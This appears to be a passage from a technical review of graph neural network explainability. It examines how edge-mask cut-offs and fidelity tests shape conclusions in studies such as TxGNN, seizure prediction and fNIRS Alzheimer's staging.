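Consider an invented graph of 1,000 edges. Ten have $g = 0.02$, forty have $g = 0.003$, and the remaining 950 have $g = 0.0002$. If we start every mask value at exactly 0.5 and treat $g$ as constant, the number of edges that pass 0.5 depends only on the size penalty:

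| Size coefficient $\alpha$ | Edges above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.005 (PyTorch Geometric's default) | 10 |
| 0.001 (DIG's default) | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 |

In a real fit, $g$ shifts as the other mask values move, so the counts wouldn't change in such clean steps. But the same model, patient and graph can still yield a small pathway or a dense network, depending on a coefficient unrelated to the cell.

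In small graphs, the random starting values can also cause an unimportant edge to finish with a mask value above 0.5. The PyTorch Geometric code draws each starting value of $M_{ij}$, the number behind the mask value, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/N}$ for $N$ nodes. For a pathway of 10 genes and 10 interactions, which the library stores as 20 directed edges, the standard deviation is 0.45. The logarithm in the formula above equals $M_{ij}$, so with the default coefficients the entropy penalty outweighs the size penalty once $M_{ij}$ exceeds $0.005 \times 20 = 0.1$. About 41% of the random draws exceed 0.1, so roughly that share of the edges with almost no effect on the prediction would drift upwards and finish above 0.5. In a graph of 2,000 edges, $M_{ij}$ would have to exceed 10, which practically never happens.

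So a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that an interaction has a 50% chance of mattering in the disease. To estimate that probability, one would need to calibrate the scores against experiments showing how often edges with a given score are relevant.

### TxGNN: a gate at 0.5

In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, a prominent biomedical application of edge masks, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) used a cut-off of 0.5. Their model, TxGNN, scores how likely each of 7,957 drugs is to treat each of 17,080 diseases, or to be unsafe for patients with that disease. About 92% of these diseases have no approved drug, so TxGNN also uses information from diseases that share genes, symptoms or other neighbours in the knowledge graph. When Huang and colleagues held out whole disease areas, TxGNN ranked the true treatments better than eight other methods in all nine areas, beating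 the next best method by 0.5% to 59.3%.

They explain the predictions with GraphMask. For an edge of relation type $r$ between nodes $i$ and $j$, the score and the gate in each layer are

$$s_{ij} = \sigma\big(w_r^\top [m_i \,\|\, m_j]\big), \qquad z_{ij} = 1 \text{ if } s_{ij} > 0.5, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the two nodes' messages and $w_r$ is a learned vector for that relation and layer. A wider tolerance for changes in the predictions would close more gates, so the number of edges above 0.5 depends on that setting as well.

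Huang and colleagues add 3 to the input of the sigmoid at the start of training, which puts the initial scores near $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$. They found that closing gates at random from the outset changed the predictions so much that training concentrated on repairing them. Because scores start near 0.95, an edge that ends with that score may not have moved during training. A low score is more informative, because training had to push it down.

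The formula also doesn't depend on which drug and disease a user asks about. The messages come from the whole knowledge graph, so an edge gets the same score for every query. The tool then shows paths of high-scoring edges between the chosen drug and disease. These edges helped to preserve predictions across many drug–disease pairs, but the score doesn't show that they mattered for this one.

On average, 14.9% of the edges scored above 0.5, or about 1.2 million of the graph's 8,063,026 edges. Huang and colleagues measured an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.890 with all edges and 0.886 with only the high-scoring edges, a loss smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.006). AUPRC fell to 0.628 with only the other 85.1% of edges.

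The result of 0.886 is partly expected, because training selected these edges to preserve the predictions. It confirms that the optimisation worked and that the model can do without most of the graph. The fall to 0.628 is stronger evidence, because the training objective did not reward poor performance from the remaining edges. However, GraphMask replaces the messages of closed gates with learned baselines, and training fitted these baselines to unimportant edges. The model was never trained to work without the important edges, so part of the fall could come from the unfamiliar input.

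A comparison with random edges would help to interpret both numbers. If a random 14.9% of the edges also gave an AUPRC of 0.85, the selected edges would be no better than chance. If removing a random 14.9% also reduced performance to around 0.63, the drop would be little evidence that the scores identify important edges. Neither outcome seems likely for a selection this effective, but the main text reports no run with an equal number of random edges. It does compare the method with GNNExplainer, integrated gradients and an information-bottleneck explainer, by keeping or removing different percentages of the top-ranked edges, and it reports that performance depended strongly on these edges. The random edges should also match the selected ones in type, because each relation has its own gate parameters. GraphMask could therefore do well by closing entire relations, such as those that place proteins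 in body parts, without distinguishing between individual interactions.

For a rare disorder of water balance caused by mutations in the gene AVPR2, TxGNN ranked amyl nitrite among its top five drugs. The explanatory path ran from the disease through AVPR2, congestive heart failure and the gene NPR1 to the drug. Huang and colleagues argue that raising NPR1 activity could counteract the excess water retention, which makes the path a reasonable hypothesis. Hospital records of 1.27 million adults support the model's predictions but don't test the paths. Doctors prescribed its top new candidates for the predicted diseases unusually often, with an average log odds ratio of 2.26, compared with 2.92 for approved uses.

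### The TxGNN user study

Twelve people took part in the user study: five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two people with experience as pharmacists. Each judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct. They saw some predictions with the explanation paths and others with only a confidence score, in a randomised and balanced order. With the paths, their accuracy was 46% higher (p = 0.044) and their confidence 49% higher (p = 0.004), but they took longer over each decision. Afterwards, 11 of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable.

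The study had only twelve participants, and Huang and colleagues did not adjust the p-values for testing several outcomes. With a simple correction for three outcomes, the result for accuracy would no longer be significant. The explanations could also have raised accuracy just by making participants more willing to agree with the model. Someone who accepted every prediction would be right 75% of the time, while accuracy without the paths must have been below 69%, because it rose by 46% and could not pass 100%. The extra time suggests that participants did think about the paths, but only separate results for the four incorrect predictions could show whether the paths helped them spot mistakes.

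The control condition had no paths, so the study also can't show whether the high-scoring edges are better than others. A third condition, with equally tidy paths made of low-scoring edges, would have tested that. Users can move the edge threshold themselves in the interface, so they can at least see that the paths depend on a cut-off.

### Explanations limited to ten or twenty edges

Other studies set the size of the explanation directly. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) trained *CGMega*, an attention-based GNN, to recognise cancer genes in a protein network, using data from a breast cancer cell line. They then used GNNExplainer to find a "gene module" for each gene, a connected subgraph of at most 20 edges within two steps of the gene. The two-step limit matches the model's two message-passing layers, but the 20-edge limit is a choice about presentation. A connected subgraph of 20 edges contains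 at most 21 genes, even if the underlying process involves more.

Li and colleagues repeated the GNNExplainer fits and obtained highly consistent modules. This tests the effect of the random start but not of the size limit. Among the modules of 358 known cancer genes, TP53 appeared in 139, ESR1 in 63 and AKT1 in 61. Another 12 genes not known to be involved in breast cancer, including XPO1 and NCOR2, each appeared in more than 20. These counts would be easier to interpret alongside the number of modules each gene could have appeared in. For TP53 that number is large, because it is a hub within two steps of a great many genes.

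Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A graph neural network-based interpretable framework*, show how a size limit can affect the shape of an explanation. Their model predicts whether a stretch of 5,000 DNA letters contains a double-strand break. Each node is one such stretch, and an edge joins two stretches that come into contact in the folded chromosome. On average, a node has 91 direct interactions and another 9,446 at the second step. They keep the ten that GNNExplainer ranks highest, about 0.1% of the total, and define the result as a connected subgraph. Their model has three layers, so it can also use information from the third step, but they did not consider those edges when selecting the ten.

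On average, an explanation included only 1.6 of the 91 direct interactions. In 58% of cases it included exactly one, and the other edges branched out beyond it. Sun and colleagues call this shape a bottleneck and propose it as a new structural unit of the genome, in which distant DNA affects a site through one or two close contacts.

Some of this shape may come from the selection rule. Direct interactions make up less than 1% of the candidates, so ten edges picked at random would usually include none. But a connected subgraph around the site needs at least one. The rule therefore favours subgraphs with one direct interaction and many indirect ones, whatever the scores are.

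To test for this kind of effect, Sun and colleagues generated random graphs of the same maximum size from random walks through the contact map. Two branching patterns accounted for over 80% of the real explanations but weren't enriched in the random graphs, so the top-ten rule doesn't fully explain the patterns. Shuffling the importance scores among the candidate edges and applying the same rule would be a closer comparison, because a random walk selects edges differently than the rule does.

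Nearly 80% of the direct interactions in the explanations lay within a single topologically associating domain (a region of the chromosome that folds mostly onto itself), a higher share than among random interactions of the same lengths. They were also more likely than the random interactions to be known chromatin loops, but not more likely to be loops between enhancers and promoters. Matching the lengths controls for distance along the chromosome, one of the more obvious alternative explanations.

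### When no edge stands out

A top-k rule returns k edges even if the ranking is mostly noise. Dissanayake, Brunner and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Predicting pyrazinamide resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis using a graph convolutional network*. Their model predicts whether a mutation in the bacterial protein PncA causes resistance to pyrazinamide, a drug that PncA must activate. The nodes are the protein's amino acids, and an edge joins any two within 12 Å of each other. Edge weights decrease exponentially with distance. They ran GNNExplainer and averaged each edge's importance over the test set, and the distribution of these averages was flat.

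Dissanayake and colleagues retrained the model without the distance weights, and the edge importances became significantly more varied, in places resembling the missing weights. The researchers suggest that the distance weights already encoded how much each edge mattered in the first model, so training did not need to favour some edges further, whereas the second model had to learn these differences.

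But they describe GNNExplainer as masking one edge at a time, whereas the PyTorch Geometric version they used fits all the mask values together. This suggests another possible reason for the flat result. When individual edges have very small effects on the prediction, the size penalty dominates and pushes all the mask values down at much the same rate. The distance weights could easily make the effects this small. The best-performing formula was $e^{-\lambda d}$ with $\lambda = 2$. If $d$ is in ångströms, two amino acids 5 Å apart have an edge weight of about 0.00005. Rerunning the explainer with a much smaller size penalty would help decide between the two explanations.

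Either way, the network as a whole was informative, even though the explainer gave flat scores that singled out no part of it. The model did worse when Dissanayake and colleagues trained it on graphs with scrambled edges that kept the same number of edges and degree distribution. Removing the distance weights lowered the F1 score from 81.6% to 78.3%. A figure of only the top ten edges would have hidden the flatness of the scores, but Dissanayake and colleagues plotted the full distribution.

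### A cut-off that reverses the finding

*Directed graph neural networks with partial directed coherence for seizure prediction* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cut-off can reverse a conclusion. The graphs are built from recordings by 28 electrodes on the scalps of people with epilepsy. Each edge's weight estimates how strongly the signal at one electrode influences the signal at another, and the model predicts whether a five-second recording was made shortly before a seizure. GNNExplainer fits a mask, which Zhao and colleagues multiply by the original edge weights. They keep the top 30% of the non-zero products, or roughly 170 edges per recording.

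To choose this percentage, Zhao and colleagues tried values from 10% to 50% and calculated network measures for each subgraph. They wanted every measure to change in the same direction before a seizure as it did in the full network. Below 30%, three measures changed in the opposite direction. One was reciprocity, the tendency of connections to run in both directions. It falls before a seizure in the full network but appeared to rise in the sparser subgraphs, because the highest-scoring edges tended to come in two-way pairs. The other two were betweenness, which measures how often an electrode lies on the shortest path between two others, and the variation in degree. Zhao and colleagues describe these as three of eight measures, although betweenness isn't among the eight listed in their results.

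The sweep is valuable because it shows that keeping 20% of the edges without checking other thresholds could have led someone to publish the opposite finding. The paper's use of the sweep is less convincing. It settles on 30% because the subgraphs then agree with the full network. It later presents this agreement as evidence that the explanations preserve the changes that precede a seizure, even though the choice of threshold had guaranteed it.

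Keeping a fixed percentage of edges also guarantees agreement on two of the eight measures, density and mean degree. The full networks averaged 554 edges before a seizure and 581 between seizures. Keeping 30% leaves about 166 and 174, so both measures are still lower before a seizure, whichever edges the explainer selects. Repeating the analysis with a random 30% of the edges would show how much of the agreement on the other measures depends on the explainer.

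Zhao and colleagues did use random edges in a different test. They removed or kept between 10% and 80% of the edges and recorded the model's accuracy. Across the whole range, removing GNNExplainer's top edges lowered accuracy more than removing random edges or those chosen by two gradient-based methods, and keeping its top edges preserved accuracy better. This supports the ranking without depending on any one cut-off. They could also have used this test to choose the cut-off, for instance the smallest percentage of edges that keeps accuracy close to that of the full graph, and then used the network measures as a separate test.

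### Removing the top 10%, and counting folds

*Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer’s Stage Assessment* used two cut-offs for different purposes. The study measured blood oxygenation at the front of the brain with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the skull. Its attention-based model classified people as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease.

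The attention weights were tested at only one cut-off. Removing the 10% of edges with the highest attention lowered macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three groups, by 0.231. Removing the same number of random edges lowered it by only 0.026, averaged over 1,000 random selections. This size-matched comparison, which TxGNN's main text lacks, applies to the top 10% as a group. A few of those edges could account for most of the drop, and repeating the test at 2%, 5% and 20% would show whether they do.

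The other cut-off selected the edges to report as potential biomarkers, which had to be among the top-ranked edges in at least three of five cross-validation folds. The folds agreed poorly, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.104 (the number of edges that two folds share divided by the number that appear in either). For sets of equal size, this means that two folds shared about 19% of their top edges.

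Whether three folds out of five is strict enough depends on how many edges would pass by chance. The 48 measurement channels form 1,128 pairs. If each fold picked 10% of them at random, about ten pairs would appear in at least three folds, but only about 0.5 in at least four. In the study, four edges appeared in four folds. By this rough calculation, they are much better supported than those that appeared in only three.

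The five folds aren't independent, because any two of the models share three-quarters of their training data. To account for this, the study shuffled the diagnoses 5,000 times and repeated the whole procedure each time, including training, explaining the model and counting folds. The shuffled runs have the same overlap, so they show how often edges recur across folds when the brain data are unrelated to the diagnosis. The reported network passed this test at p < 0.05, corrected for the number of edges tested.

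### How to justify a cut-off

The simplest check is to try a range of cut-offs and record, for each one, how well the model performs with only the selected edges, how well it performs without them, and whether the biological finding still holds. The exact cut-off hardly matters if the finding holds from 5% to 40%, but a finding that appears only between 28% and 33% depends on it. If the researcher also uses the sweep to choose the cut-off, the criterion should be something other than the result the paper reports, preferably measured on separate data. The fNIRS study carefully swept a different threshold, the minimum correlation for drawing an edge in the input graph, from 0.2 to 0.6. That sweep shows that the input networks were stable, but not that the top 10% of attention weights was a good cut-off.

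A sweep can't show what the same procedure would produce without any real signal. For that, the researcher needs a null distribution, and the right one depends on the claim:

| Procedure | What stays the same | What a difference from the real result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pick random edges in the same number | The trained model | The model depends on the selected edges more than on typical ones |
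| Shuffle the scores and apply the same rule | The graph and the selection rule | The subgraph's shape depends on the scores |
| Shuffle the labels, retrain and explain again | The data and the whole procedure | The selection depends on a link between the data and the diagnosis |

A null distribution can also set the cut-off. One way is to shuffle the labels many times, record the highest edge score from each run, and keep only edges whose scores with the true labels exceed 95% of these maxima. If the data were unrelated to the labels, any edges would pass this cut-off in only about 5% of studies.

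Setting a threshold from the largest values found in models trained on shuffled labels works badly with raw mask values. GNNExplainer fits a mask to whatever the model predicts, and a model trained on shuffled labels may memorise its training patients. The explainer would then find edges that support those predictions and raise their mask values towards 1, so no real edge could exceed the threshold. Recurrence across folds is a better quantity to compare, because a model that has memorised noise is less likely to select the same edges when the patients change.

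Retraining hundreds of models may take too much compute for a network the size of TxGNN's. A comparison with random edges of the same number and type requires only the trained model, so there is little reason to omit it.

Whatever the cut-off, a paper can publish the score of every edge, along with the software library, its version and the penalty coefficients. Readers can then apply a different rule and see which edges narrowly missed inclusion in the figure. Cutting off after the tenth edge follows a real gap in the ranking if that edge scored 0.71 and the eleventh 0.20, but if the eleventh scored 0.70, the scores don't support the distinction.

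## Testing faithfulness by removing edges

A cut-off turns a ranking of edges into an explanation subgraph, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on the edges in that subgraph. To test this, researchers usually keep only those edges or remove them, rerun the model and record how its output changes.

### Two scores and a curve

Let $G$ be the full graph, $S$ the salient edges, $G \setminus S$ the graph without them, and $p(\hat y \mid G)$ the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. In *GNNShap* (2024), the two standard fidelity scores, averaged over $N$ predictions, are

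$$\mathrm{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|p(\hat y_i \mid G_i) - p(\hat y_i \mid S_i)\big|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|p(\hat y_i \mid G_i) - p(\hat y_i \mid G_i \setminus S_i)\big|$$

Fid− measures sufficiency by giving the model only the salient edges, so a value near 0 is good. Fid+ measures necessity by removing those edges, so a high value is good.

The two interchangeable edges from the GNNExplainer example show why a study needs both scores. That model's predicted probability was 0.953 with either edge or both, and 0.047 with neither. An explanation with only one of the edges has a perfect Fid− of 0 but the worst possible Fid+, also 0. An explanation with both edges has the same Fid− but a Fid+ of 0.91. GNNExplainer also optimises something close to Fid−, so a good Fid− partly confirms that its optimisation worked.

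Small differences in definition can change the result. With the absolute values above, a rise in probability from 0.6 to 0.9 counts the same as a fall from 0.6 to 0.3. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* compares classes instead of probabilities, so in a two-class task a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as no change. The size of the explanation also affects the result, so *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) compares only explanations that contain the same share of the edges.

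With a deletion curve, the researcher doesn't have to choose a single number of edges to remove. The researcher removes the top-ranked 10% of edges, then the top 20%, and so on, and plots the change in output against the fraction removed. The area under the curve is large if the output changes early. A second curve can be plotted by removing the lowest-ranked edges first. If the ranking is good, the output should then stay unchanged for as long as possible.

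Redundancy also affects these curves. Suppose a graph has ten edges, and only two interchangeable ones matter. If a ranking places them first and second, the probability stays at 0.953 after the first removal and drops to 0.047 after the second. The area up to 50% removal is 0.32. If a mask keeps only one of them and the other gets zero weight and is ranked sixth, the area is 0, even though the model uses the top-ranked edge.

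### Graphs unlike the training data

The main objection to all of these scores is that a graph stripped of edges may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the graphs the model was trained on. The model's output could then change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the missing edges were unimportant. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of molecules that cause mutations because they contain an NO₂ group. The correct explanation has only two edges, and a model trained on whole molecules cannot be relied on to handle a two-edge fragment sensibly.

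The problem is usually worse for Fid− than for Fid+. If 20 of a network's 2,000 edges are salient, Fid+ removes 1% of the edges and Fid− removes the other 99%.

*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) tested how serious this is with three edge rankings of known quality. One put the known relevant edges first, one put them last, and one was random. The reversed ranking had the best sufficiency score on a dataset of digit images converted to graphs, and the random ranking had the best score on a synthetic dataset. These results alone don't prove that the scores are wrong, since a model may rely on edges other than the ones its designers consider relevant.

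Another of their experiments largely rules that out. They built graphs whose class depended on whether they contained a house-shaped or a grid-shaped motif, and removed the edges outside the motifs first. The model's accuracy fell, but it didn't fall when they fine-tuned the model on the reduced graphs. The remaining edges therefore still contained the information the model needed, and the original drop came from the reduced graphs being unfamiliar to it.

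Comparing the results with those from removing random edges solves part of this problem and takes little extra work. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) used random importance scores as a baseline and found that most explainers beat it on both fidelity scores. Such a comparison is more informative than a raw score, and TxGNN's deletion results lacked one. But the two altered graphs can be unusual in different ways. Removing twenty random edges spreads the changes across the network, whereas removing twenty connected edges may cut a gene off from all its neighbours.

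### Retraining on the reduced graphs

GInX-Eval fine-tunes the model on reduced graphs before testing it on them. For each explainer, Amara and colleagues removed the top-ranked 10% of edges from every training and test graph, fine-tuned the model on the reduced training graphs and measured its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. They repeated this at higher percentages. A large fall in accuracy means that the removed edges held information that the model couldn't recover from the rest of the graph.

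By this test, several popular explainers did no better than chance. Removing random edges did more damage than removing those chosen by integrated gradients, PGExplainer or three other methods, while GNNExplainer was competitive with the known answers. However, on all but one of the datasets with known answers, removing random edges also did about as much damage as removing the known relevant ones. Amara and colleagues suggest that relevant edges depend on each other, so losing a few of them at random is enough to do the damage. Because the test barely separates correct answers from random ones, it provides little evidence about how good the explainers are.

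Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing five explainers at nine removal levels requires 45 rounds of fine-tuning, plus an explanation for every training graph. Amara and colleagues therefore recommend retraining for checking other metrics, not for routine use.

The removed edges can also reveal the class. If an explainer removes the house from one class of graphs and the grid from the other, the model can learn to tell the classes apart by the gaps. Its accuracy then stays high, so the explanation looks useless even though it is correct.

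The biggest drawback of fine-tuning in a study of faithfulness is that it produces a different model. If the original model relied on one of two interchangeable edges, the fine-tuned model can use the other with no loss of accuracy. GInX-Eval therefore measures which edges are needed to predict the label. This is a legitimate thing to measure, but it is different from measuring which edges the original model's output depended on.

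In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) take this further by training new models with a penalty for relying on nodes outside the explanation, then testing them on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. An explainer scores well if its explanations improve performance on these graphs. They reason that causal features should keep predicting the label when other features of the graph change. This test could expose explanations that score well on fidelity because they accurately describe a model's reliance on a misleading pattern. However, the study required 11,200 models, and a feature that keeps predicting the label may still not be a cause of it.

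### Removing fewer edges

Zheng and colleagues proposed Robust Fidelity, a test that does not change the model. It removes only a random part of the explanation, or of everything outside it, and averages the result over many draws. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the fraction removed, and $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary fidelity. The altered graphs stay closer to the training data than they do under ordinary fidelity, and the only extra computation is more runs of the model.

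But removing fewer edges makes the test less sensitive. Suppose an explanation has ten edges, including the interchangeable pair, and no other edge affects the predicted class. Removing all ten always changes the predicted class. Removing a random five removes both edges of the pair only 22% of the time, and removing one edge never does. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, every explanation scores 0. A low score could therefore mean that the edges are unimportant or that the model has a substitute for each of them.

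In a later paper, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, point out two remaining weaknesses. Some models react badly even to small changes, and a fixed fraction of a large explanation is still a lot of edges. F-Fidelity addresses both by fine-tuning a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fraction $\beta$ of the whole. The test then never removes more than that. For an explanation of $s$ edges in a graph with $|E|$ edges, the fraction removed is

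$$\alpha_+ = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta |E|}{s}\right)$$

The random removals don't depend on any explainer, so they can't leak the class through an explainer's choice of edges, and the same fine-tuned copy of the model can be used for every comparison.

To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation, so that they knew the correct quality ranking. They then correlated this ranking with each metric's scores for removing the most important parts. A correlation of −1 means the metric ranked the explanations correctly, and +1 means it ranked them in reverse. In one of the harder image experiments, ordinary fidelity reached 0.81, retraining 0.99, Robust Fidelity 0.20 and F-Fidelity −0.60. On text, ordinary fidelity was already almost perfect because the models worked well even with words missing. The main experiments cover images, time series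 and text, so it is unclear how well F-Fidelity works on gene networks. Zheng and colleagues also suggest first removing random parts of the input to see how fast accuracy falls, a quick check that would transfer easily to these networks. If accuracy hardly falls, ordinary fidelity may be good enough.

Capping the number of edges removed also helps in choosing a cut-off. Suppose a graph has 100 edges, ten of which matter equally, and a correct ranking places those ten first. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 1$, the test never removes more than five edges. If the explanation has five to ten edges, all five removed edges are relevant, but if it has 20, only 2.5 of them are relevant on average. The score therefore starts to fall once the explanation grows beyond ten edges, which is the right size. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this, but only for rankings that are already correct.

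F-Fidelity needs the training data, and its scores apply to the fine-tuned copy of the model. Training with randomly removed edges leads a model to use every available source of the same information, much as GSAT's random dropping does. The copy may therefore also rely on edges that the original model did not use.

### Replacing messages with noise

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, trace part of the problem to masking itself. Multiplying messages by numbers below 1 makes them smaller as well as less informative, and the effect builds up with depth. If a mask halves every message in three linear layers, a signal that travels three steps arrives at an eighth of its strength. Luo and colleagues found this shrinkage even when they used the correct explanation. Their alternative blends each message $m$ with a random vector $\epsilon$ of the same length:

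$$\tilde m = \sqrt{\rho}\; m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon$$

The message is intact at $\rho = 1$ and pure noise at $\rho = 0$, but its average squared length is the same for every value of $\rho$. This method requires access to the model's internal messages and repeated sampling, with 16 draws by default.

Noise did keep the model closer to its normal behaviour. The table gives the average loss of support for the original prediction on two tasks about rings in molecules, when the researchers kept either the correct edges or a random set of matching size:

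| Task | Masking, correct edges | Masking, random edges | Noise, correct edges | Noise, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rings | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Largest ring | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Luo and colleagues take the smaller losses as a success, and they may be one for the purpose of building a better explainer. The results are less encouraging as a test of faithfulness, which should separate correct edges from random ones. On the second task, masking produced a gap of 0.12 between them, and noise produced no gap in the right direction.

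The guarantee about length also applies to each message separately, not to their sum. If 25 neighbours send identical messages of length 1, the sum has length 25. If independent random vectors of the same length replace those messages, the sum typically has length about 5, because random directions largely cancel out. Noise could therefore weaken the pooled signal at a hub, and a vector in a random direction may be as unlike the messages in training as a vector of zeros.

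### Two ways to remove an edge

These replies change how many edges the test removes or how the model is prepared, but they don't specify what removing an edge means. Amara and colleagues found that deleting edges outright and setting their weights to zero gave different top-three explainers on five of six datasets. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* objected to an earlier test that set the features of the explanation's nodes to zero, because those nodes could still pass messages along their edges.

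Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish structural deletion from message suppression. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the graph, including node degrees and attention weights. Message suppression sets the edge's message to zero but leaves the edge in place and all those quantities unchanged.

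Suppose a node takes the mean of three messages, 3, 3 and 9, and we remove the first two:

| | Values in the mean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact graph | 3, 3, 9 | 5 |
| Structural deletion | 9 | 9 |
| Message suppression | 0, 0, 9 | 3 |

If a higher value means a higher predicted risk of disease, deleting the two edges suggests that they were lowering that risk and suppressing them suggests that they were raising it, although both results are correct for the same model.

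The same happens in the earlier attention example, where deleting neighbour A raised the pooled value from 0.59 to 5. Suppressing A's message instead lowers the pooled value from 0.59 to 0.50.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions and the final readout uses only the node representations. First, adding a message of zero must not change the pooled value. A sum meets this condition, but a mean doesn't, because the zero still counts in the denominator. Second, the coefficient on each remaining edge must not depend on which other edges exist. GIN meets both conditions, while GCN's degree-based coefficients and GATv2's normalised attention weights fail the second.

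The proof goes layer by layer. Both operations start from the same node features. Under the two conditions, the first layer pools the same remaining messages with the same coefficients, so it passes identical representations to the second layer, and so on. When a layer uses a sum but its coefficients can change, the difference at node $v$ after the first pooling step is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u\ \text{remaining}} \big(c_{uv}^{\text{after}} - c_{uv}^{\text{before}}\big)\, m_{uv}$$

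where $m_{uv}$ is the message from $u$. The removed edges don't appear in this formula. If we write the mean above as a sum with coefficients of 1/3, the only remaining message is 9 and its coefficient rises from 1/3 to 1. The difference is $\frac{2}{3} \cdot 9 = 6$, which is the gap between 9 and 3.

How much this matters in a biological network depends on how many edges the test removes and where. In a GCN, deleting one of a gene's two edges raises the coefficient of the other by 22%, but deleting one of a hub's 200 edges raises the coefficients of the rest by only 0.25%. Fid− removes far more edges, so it can change the coefficients much more. For example, a GCN gives a gene with 53 neighbours a coefficient of 1/54 for its own features. If the explanation keeps only one of those neighbours, structural deletion raises that coefficient to 1/2, so the gene's own data count 27 times as much.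 Suppression avoids this jump but leaves the gene with a much smaller total signal than it ever received in training.

### Does the choice change which ranking wins?

An explainer also has to weaken edges to compute their scores, so the ambiguity about what removing an edge means affects both the scores and the test. Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of integrated gradients, one based on structural deletion and one on message suppression, and tested each version's edge ranking with both operations. They used nine graph-classification datasets, four synthetic and five real, with GIN, GCN and GATv2 models of two to five layers and ten random seeds for each depth. They measured fidelity as the area under the deletion curve up to 50% removal.

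All nine GIN datasets behaved as the theorem predicts, with outputs that agreed to within 0.00001. For GCN and GATv2, 11 combinations of dataset and model were good enough to analyse. In 10 of them, the relative fidelity of the two rankings depended on the operation used in the test. In nine, each ranking won the test that matched its own construction. Some of the results were:

| Dataset and model | Lead of the deletion ranking when tested by deletion | Lead of the suppression ranking when tested by suppression |
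|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |

In the fourth row, the suppression ranking won both tests, but by a much larger margin on the test that matched it. Among the 11, only the fifth row shows no clear dependence on the test. These results are fairly convincing for this explainer because the experiments used ten seeds.

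The evidence for GNNExplainer is weaker. PyTorch Geometric's version applies its mask to messages after the model has computed degrees, so it counts as suppression, yet many studies test its explanations by deleting edges from the graph. When Di Mauro and colleagues kept these rankings fixed and changed only the test, fidelity differed in 7 of the 11 combinations, sometimes favouring deletion and sometimes suppression. They also built a version that masks the graph structure, but each version did better than the other on its matching test in only four combinations. Restarting GNNExplainer often gave quite different rankings, which makes any systematic difference between the versions hard to detect, and the researchers call this part of their work exploratory.

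The conclusion for some datasets also changed when the researchers measured the effect on the probability or on the margin between classes instead of on the logit. The main experiment could remove one direction of an undirected edge and leave the other. Removing both directions together also changed the conclusion for some datasets, and the ranking's relative fidelity then depended on the test in all 11 combinations.

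None of the datasets is a gene or protein network, and all three GATv2 results come from molecular datasets. The theorem applies to any graph, but the size of the effect in an interactome has not yet been measured.

### Faithfulness scores that disagree

Even when researchers agree on what removing an edge means, different faithfulness tests can give different results. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) describe existing metrics with one template, which defines each metric by the changes to the graph that are allowed and the way the change in output is measured. They prove that, depending on the model and the graph, allowing a different set of changes can move an explanation's score by as much as the scale permits.

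In their milder practical example, they compared the sufficiency of explanations from three self-explainable models on a synthetic dataset. When the allowed changes included replacing the part of the graph outside the explanation with another graph's, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78. When the test only removed random edges, GSAT led 84 to 82. These differences are close to the variation between seeds, so the example shows that close rankings are fragile, but not that a bad explainer can easily come first.

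Fid+ has a more systematic fault, which is that it doesn't penalize explanations for including irrelevant edges. If only one edge in an explanation matters, removing the whole explanation gives the same Fid+ whether that edge is alone or accompanied by 500 irrelevant ones. Robust Fidelity has the same fault, because each edge has the same chance of being removed however large the explanation is. Azzolin and colleagues instead remove a fixed number of edges, based on the average graph size in the dataset. If that number is two, the relevant edge is removed 40% of the time from an explanation of five edges but only 4% of the time from one of 50. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the Robust Fidelity score for necessity rose from 18 to 21, while their own score fell from 54 to 34.

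An older measure, from *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022), tests whether importance scores predict how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Fid+ instead tests the effect of removing edges completely. Both are reasonable definitions of faithfulness, but they can disagree sharply. For the interchangeable pair, weakening both edges a little has no effect, so scores of 0 and 0 are perfect on the older measure, while the scores of 3 and 3 from integrated gradients are wrong because they predict a fall. But removing both edges changes the prediction completely, which Fid+ would count in favour of integrated gradients.

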